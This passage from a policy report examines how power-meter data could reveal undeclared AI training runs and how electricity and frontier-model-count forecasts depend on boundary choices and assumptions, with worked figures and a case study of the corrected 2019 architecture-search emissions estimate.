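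Some of the assumptions are optimistic. If half of the visits to the right site failed, inspectors would need to make twice as many. Another assumption is the rule that a cluster is noticeable at smaller sites. Parshall tested a simple version of this rule on records from 804 real meters, flagging any meter whose monthly energy use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. When Parshall added the load of a simulated cluster to the records, the test missed 17–26% of the clusters at sites where it should have worked. Allowing for these misses roughly doubles the number of inspections again. With both corrections, the figure for a 10^26 run rises to around 10,600 inspections a year, still only about a third of OSHA's total.

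Parshall also leaves out electricity that a site generates for itself. This gap matters because many AI companies are turning to their own gas turbines, although large turbines are hard to overlook.

This kind of search has some precedent. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the electricity flowing into parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded. It credits the whole programme with cutting theft by more than 80%. The comparison finds only electricity that nobody is paying for, so this case is weaker evidence that a similar search would find a cluster whose owner pays the bill.

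Scher and colleagues are much less optimistic about small clusters, rating power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. The difference seems to come mainly from who reads the meters. Parshall assumes the inspectors can trust the data from a whole country's grid, which is plausible when a government is monitoring its own country. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side could search its own grid this way but would have trouble proving to the other that it had done so honestly.

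### The rhythm of a training run

The method of Kimpson and colleagues relies on how power draw changes from moment to moment. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because thousands of chips follow it together, it should be visible in the whole building's power draw. A service that answers users has no such common rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

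Real training runs speed up and slow down slightly, for example when a chip overheats, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency can lose track of them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divide a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measure how strong each frequency is in each piece, and search for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually. Engineers have used the same technique to follow ships by sonar.

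They tried this on simulated data centres in which one large job, either training or answering users, took 90% of the AI power and smaller training jobs took the rest. They set the alarm to go off in 1% of recordings without a large training run. It then detected every run with a steady or mildly drifting rhythm, and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

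A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute recordings would still produce about three false alarms a day at an honest operator's data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive recordings. Their combined test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had nearly the same effect, because each reading then covered a whole cycle and the highs and lows cancelled out. Some meters filter out fast changes before recording them and would need about 3.4 readings a second.

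The main weakness of this evidence is that all the recordings were simulated. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of user traffic against a real service. The power cycles in training may also be slower than they assume. Parshall analysed power logs from three real training jobs on 8 or 16 H100s and found cycles of 10 to 16 seconds, well outside the range the detector searches. These small jobs don't show how a large cluster behaves, but a practical system would probably have to search a wider range.

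An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Other programs, including large batches of AI inference, can produce the same cycle, as can the circuits that manage a chip's power. An inspector would need to know which of these cycles are normal at a given site. Detection is weaker when an operator tries to hide a training run, although Kimpson and colleagues found that effective hiding would make the training considerably more expensive.

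### What an annual total leaves out

A data centre's annual total doesn't show whether it trained models or answered users' questions. More frequent readings reveal more about the work.

| Interval between readings | Readings per year | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | Total energy |
| One month | 12 | A lasting rise or fall in load |
| 15 minutes | 35,040 | Whether the site runs day and night, and when it stops |
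| Half a second | 63 million | The rhythm of a training run |

The 15-minute readings are enough for most of Parshall's search, and about 85% of American commercial meters can already provide them. These readings can't show the rhythm, because each one averages over about 900 one-second cycles. Many meters measure power thousands of times a second internally but store only the total for each interval. Some newer meters could report more detail, but for older ones the utility would have to install another device.

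Even the fastest meter gives only a rough idea of how much computing took place. The rhythm of the power draw shows that many chips are working in step, but not how many operations they perform. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in a companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, that total energy only weakly limits how many operations could have been performed. A power meter could therefore expose an undeclared training run, but it couldn't establish whether the run had exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

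### What the rules would have to record

Existing disclosure rules for data centres were not designed for this kind of check. The records behind Europe's annual totals would need at least three additions to support an inspection.

An inspector needs to know where each meter is and what equipment is behind it. A signal that is clear at one building can be lost among neighbouring loads further up the grid, and power equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken it too. Position also matters for comparing totals. At a site with 100 MW of IT load, an error of 0.01 in the PUE amounts to 1 MW, enough to run about 1,000 H100s. With only a reading for the whole site, an inspector couldn't tell those chips from slightly inefficient cooling. Separate meters for the servers and the cooling would remove most of this uncertainty.

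The records would also have to state the meter's time resolution, meaning how often it takes a reading and the period over which it averages each one. Two readings a second would not reveal a one-second rhythm if each were an average over the previous full second.

Finally, the inspector would need the number and type of chips behind each meter. European operators already add up the nominal power of all their IT equipment to see whether they must report, but that total doesn't show how much belongs to AI chips. With a list of chips, an inspector could work out the highest load the declared hardware should produce and ask about any reading above it.

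Collecting all this would intrude on privacy. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded a threshold, to help find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over the practice. According to court filings, the threshold had fallen to about 3.8 kW by 2023, which a large household could reach. A search for AI chips could use a threshold several times higher and leave out homes, since Parshall considers a 16-chip cluster in a home very unlikely. American law also gives businesses less protection from inspection than homes. But some bakeries and cold stores that run all night would still have to explain their power use to an inspector.

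For AI companies, the larger drawback is the loss of secrecy. A competitor could learn from half-second power readings when a training run started, how often it failed and how long each step took. There is no good reason to publish these readings, and an inspector may not need to remove them from the site. The meter, or a computer beside it, could run the test there and report only whether it had found a training rhythm when the operator had declared no training.

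## How boundary choices move electricity and policy forecasts

Meters record only past electricity use, but grid planners and legislators need estimates for years ahead. Analysts make these estimates in three main ways. They multiply the number of chips in use by the power each one draws, the size of planned data centres by the load they expect there, or the number of AI tasks by the energy per task. Each method can produce its own errors, only some of which come from the choice of boundary.

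### Counting chips

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab forecast the electricity use of American data centres from equipment sales. For each type of equipment, they take the number of machines installed the year before, add the year's shipments and subtract the machines that have reached the end of an assumed lifetime. Then

electricity = installed machines × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE.

The shipment figures come mostly from IDC, a market research company. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also starts from IDC's equipment data, then adds cooling and other building loads (IEA, *Data centre modelling approach presentation*, 2025).

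Using rated power in this formula makes the forecast too high. For 2030, Smith and colleagues assume that a server answering users' requests is utilised 20% of the time and draws 20% of its rated power when idle. If it draws full rated power while working, it averages 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2) = 36% of its rating, so using the rating would overestimate its electricity use by a factor of 2.8. For a training server at 80% utilisation, the overestimate would be only 19%. Both are estimation errors rather than effects of the boundary, which is the whole server in every case.

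Leaving equipment out makes a forecast too low. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2030, of which AI servers account for 55%. Counting only those servers would give about 357 TWh. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from 2024, included GPUs but no other AI chips. The update adds custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs, which made up 27% of the accelerators shipped in 2024.

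The geographical boundary is uncertain too. IDC has only worldwide figures for custom accelerators, and Smith and colleagues assign all of these accelerators to the United States in their main forecast. Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands, among other places, so the share assigned to the United States is somewhat too high.

Even the definition of a chip can cause errors. IDC has cut its forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising its revenue forecasts, because the industry is moving to fewer but more powerful chips. IDC counts each future high-end GPU as the number of NVIDIA B300s that would contain the same amount of silicon. An analyst who multiplied that count by the power draw of a larger future chip would count some of the silicon twice.

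The table shows how much the forecast for 2030 changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | US data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Main forecast | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom accelerators | 664 TWh |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Higher idle power and busier servers for inference | 782 TWh |
| Most extreme combinations | 521–843 TWh |

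The boundary is the same in every row. Idle power and utilisation, for which measurements are scarce, have the largest individual effect.

### Forecasts side by side

IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024 and will use 945 TWh in 2030. The agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, hardly changes the 2030 figure. Gartner (2026), a business research company, expects much faster growth. For the United States, Berkeley Lab (2025) gives the results of its 2024 report, which Smith and colleagues have since updated.

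| Forecast | What it counts | Recent use | Forecast use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 report | All data centres, world | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh (2030) |
| IEA, 2026 update | All data centres, world | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) |
| Gartner, June 2026 | All data centres, world | 447 TWh (2025) | 565 TWh (2026), over 1,200 TWh (2030) |
| Gartner, June 2026 | AI servers only, without cooling, world | 95 TWh (2025) | 175 TWh (2026), 258 TWh (2027) |
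| Berkeley Lab, 2024 report | All data centres, US | 176 TWh (2023) | 325–580 TWh (2028) |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 update | All data centres except cryptocurrency mining, US | 192 TWh (2024) | 464 TWh (2028), 649 TWh (2030) |

All of these are estimates of energy actually used, rather than of rated power or requested grid connections.

Some of the largest disagreements are between forecasts with nearly the same boundary. The IEA's 2025 report implies that American data centres will use about 430 TWh in 2030, and Smith and colleagues' figure is 51% higher. Both forecasts start from equipment shipments and include cooling. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about how many servers and accelerators companies will buy.

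Gartner's forecast has changed almost as quickly. In November, Gartner (2025) expected 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later it expected more than 1,200. Its estimate for 2025 barely changed, from 448 to 447 TWh, so a change of boundary probably doesn't explain the increase.

Analysts disagree even about current American data center electricity use. Gartner puts it at about 204 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, while Smith and colleagues' growth rates imply about 302 TWh. The EIA's planned survey could help settle which is closer.

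The boundary matters more when a forecast singles out AI. Gartner's 175 TWh for AI servers is 31% of the 2026 total, but another 195 TWh goes to "cooling and other infrastructure". Assigning part of this to AI in proportion to its servers' electricity use would raise AI's share of the total to 47%. That is probably too high, because AI facilities tend to have efficient cooling. With the PUE of 1.145 that Smith and colleagues estimate for American AI facilities, the share would be about 35%. A journalist could therefore report AI's share of data centre electricity as anything from 31% to 47% using the same server figures.

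The IEA sets its boundary around buildings rather than servers. It estimates that electricity use in "AI-focused data centres" grew by 50% in 2025, while Gartner's figure for AI servers grew by 84%. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because the IEA's category includes everything in a specialised building but presumably leaves out AI servers elsewhere.

### Announced power and power in use

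Forecasts based on construction plans or requests for grid connections tend to be too high if the analyst assumes that companies will build everything they announce and run it at full power.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 proposals since 2021 for campuses of more than 100 megawatts (MW). Together they total 306 gigawatts (GW), including 181 GW announced in 2025. Running at full power all year, these sites would use about 2,700 TWh, more than five times the IEA's estimate for all data centres in 2025.

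Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposed sites, and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it counts on only 25% of the announced power. It also expects operators to use 50 to 80% of their capacity on average, because some halls are partly empty and servers are not always busy. With both corrections, the 306 GW would use 335 to 536 TWh a year, between an eighth and a fifth of the uncorrected figure. Uptime's own upper figure of 850 TWh does not follow from the 25% rule, because it would require 121 GW of capacity at 80% use, or 39% of the announced total.

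A data centre's grid connection is larger than its average load. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity, because they need spare equipment and time for maintenance. Their 649 TWh for 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW, which requires about 148 GW of connections. Electricity use can also rise without larger connections. In the scenario with busier servers and higher idle power, it rises by a fifth while the connections stay the same size, because the equipment is the same.

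Readers of Gartner's release could easily confuse capacity with average power use. It gives worldwide "power demand" as 132 GW in 2026 without defining the term, but its estimate of electricity use that year, 565 TWh, works out to an average of only 64.5 GW. The larger figure is probably some kind of capacity. Anyone who multiplied it by the hours in a year would get 1,156 TWh, about twice Gartner's estimate.

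Forecasts based on connection requests can also be too low. About a third of the 2025 proposals in Uptime's data would generate at least some of their own power, and a utility might see little or none of that load. Counting the capacity of on-site generators instead would make the forecast too high, since the IEA finds that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand.

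Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by estimating the capacity of individual sites as companies build them. Its researchers count cooling units in satellite images, read permits and use company disclosures. When they know the number of chips, they use the formula

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14,

where 1.14 covers other IT equipment such as network switches. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then multiplies IT power by a PUE for peak conditions, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility.

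Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) applies this approach to the data centre in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceXAI. The GPU servers account for about 830 MW and all IT equipment for 946 MW. The table adds two rough figures calculated from Epoch AI's standard ratios.

| What the figure covers | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| AI chips alone | about 540 MW |
| GPU servers | about 830 MW |
| All IT equipment | 946 MW |
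| Whole facility at peak | about 1,320 MW |

The highest of the four figures for the same site on the same day is 2.4 times the lowest. All four measure capacity rather than average draw. At full power all year, the IT equipment would use 8.3 TWh. If it averaged 76% of capacity, like the most heavily loaded H100 servers in the Brookhaven and MLPerf measurements, it would use 6.3 TWh.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That margin is as large as the difference between the power used by IT equipment and the power used by the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) now ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 MW, but a 10% lead is well within the error. Adding up all the sites would still miss much of the world's AI computing, because Epoch AI estimates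 that its database covers 46% of it, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

### A billion people

A forecast can also start from what people do with AI. Bahi gives a simple conversion for this. If a billion people each use E watt-hours (Wh) a day, their average power draw is

power in GW = E / 24.

The billion people cancel the billion watts in a gigawatt, and 24 is the number of hours in a day. The table applies the formula to Google's narrow and wide figures for a text prompt and to Bahi's reference value of 150 Wh for a coding-agent task.

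| Daily use by each of a billion people | Energy per person | Average draw | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers at 0.10 Wh | 1 Wh | 0.04 GW | 0.4 TWh |
| Ten short answers at 0.24 Wh | 2.4 Wh | 0.10 GW | 0.9 TWh |
| One agent task at 150 Wh | 150 Wh | 6.25 GW | 55 TWh |

Using 0.24 Wh instead of 0.10 Wh adds 0.06 GW, only part of which is due to the boundary. Replacing the ten answers with one agent task adds about 6 GW. Widening the boundary of Bahi's agent-task value to include idle machines, at Google's 10% share, would raise the result from 6.25 GW to about 6.9 GW. The published range for the task has a much larger effect, giving results from 2.5 to 12 GW.

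This kind of forecast will be too low if it multiplies the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts, or if it leaves out training. It will be too high if it uses today's energy per task and that figure keeps falling. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. Another tenfold drop would reduce the forecast for the agent task to about 0.6 GW, unless people responded by running ten times as many tasks.

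Short answers alone can't explain the electricity that AI servers use. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. To use up Gartner's 175 TWh for 2026, a billion people would each have to request about 2,000 answers a day at 0.24 Wh, or slightly more than three agent tasks. (Some of the 175 TWh goes to training. Smith and colleagues assume that training took 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030.)

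Kauf (2026) similarly argues in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* that current investment and projected electricity use imply surging growth in new uses such as agents. This inference is reasonable, but it starts from the hardware forecast, so the expected growth in agents isn't independent evidence that the forecast is right. If companies are buying more chips than users will need, the servers will be idle more often and the forecast will be too high.

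### The 2019 architecture search

A well-known 2019 estimate shows how far a calculation can go wrong when outsiders have to guess what the computers were doing. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published it in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, one of the first studies of the energy used to train language models. The estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a program tries many model designs to find a good one. Google researchers had used such a search to develop a language model called the Evolved Transformer.

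The Google team had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. Strubell and her co-authors knew that a large Transformer model took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, during which the computer drew 1.515 kilowatts. They used an industry-average PUE of 1.58:

979,000,000 / 300,000 × 84 hours = 274,120 hours

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours.

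At the average carbon intensity of American electricity, this came to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. The press widely repeated the comparison with cars.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, corrected an earlier estimate of emissions from the Evolved Transformer architecture search. The company's records showed that the search used 7,500 kilowatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, so the earlier estimate was about 88 times too high.

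Patterson and colleagues attributed a factor of 18.7 to a misunderstanding of the search. The program had tested small models as stand-ins and scaled up only the best design, whereas the 2019 calculation assumed full-size models throughout. The remaining factor of 4.7 came from the equipment. Google's data centre had a PUE of 1.10, which accounts for a factor of 1.4, and its TPUs used less energy than P100s for the same work, which accounts for a factor of 3.3. The carbon intensity of the electricity was almost identical in the two calculations.

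None of the overestimate came from the boundary. Both calculations covered the servers and the building for the whole search, and the correction even included some equipment, such as fans, that the 2019 formula left out. Strubell and her co-authors had no access to Google's records, so it was sensible to assume average American conditions. The misunderstanding about model size caused far more of the error, and a published energy figure from Google would have prevented it.

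Many readers then made a separate mistake by treating the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one model. A developer runs the search once, and anyone can then train the resulting design. In a 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training the Evolved Transformer once emitted about 2.4 kilograms, roughly 120,000 times less than the disputed figure. A forecaster who multiplied 284 tonnes by the number of language models trained each year would have made both errors.

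### How many models will exceed the thresholds

Regulators also need forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold, because that number affects how many staff they need. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected a median of 165 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, the median was 81 and the 90% interval was 45 to 148.

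Their historical data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists estimated training compute. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because the entries were probably incomplete. The projection then has four steps:

1. Total AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4, from a forecast of chip supply and use, and 6.3, from the historical growth in training compute, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
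2. Training released models takes 40% of this computing in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and models ten times larger receive about ten times as much compute in total, as in the past.
4. A program draws models of different sizes until they have used up the available compute, and repeats this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

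The boundary affects the projection through the database and the second step. Kumar and Manning count synthetic data generation among the other uses, and Epoch AI's training estimates also leave it out. This makes their projection too low as a forecast of how many models European law will cover. Other differences have the opposite effect. For example, some of the models will never reach the European market, and some may not be general-purpose.

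Kumar and Manning don't test what would happen if the compute estimates for all models were wrong by a factor of two, but interpolating between their projections for different thresholds gives a rough answer for the end of 2028.

| Threshold | If true compute is half the estimate | Median projection | If true compute is twice the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 133–140 models | 165 models | 190–204 models |
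| 10^26 FLOP | 58–65 models | 81 models | 100–106 models |

The ranges come from two ways of interpolating, and the top right figure is an extrapolation. A twofold error changes the European count by about a fifth and the American one by about a quarter. It is equivalent to moving the forecast by six months, because compute doubles in that time at 4.1-fold annual growth. The published intervals are much wider, mainly because the growth rate and the size of the largest model are uncertain. Assuming 3.4-fold annual growth instead of 4.1-fold would by itself halve the total compute after four years.

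The early evidence fits the projection. The projected median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24. By April 2025 the count was about 30, after six additions in two months. At that pace, the total would reach about 90 by the end of 2026, above the projected median of 77 but within the range of 51 to 119. This is an extrapolation, so a proper test needs an actual count for 2026.

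For the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the projection for the end of 2026 is 12 to 38 models, with a median of 24, compared with two in April 2025. Outsiders would have trouble checking the current number, since Kaplan's statement about Claude implies that public estimates have put some models on the wrong side of the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could eventually provide a better count for Europe because developers must notify the Commission themselves.

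Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the compute of the largest model. They project that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest one would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear upward trend. Such a rule would also be less sensitive to errors in measuring compute, because doubling every estimate would not change the ratios between models or the number covered. That advantage would disappear if developers used different boundaries. A company that left the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the figure for the largest model would lower the threshold for everyone else.
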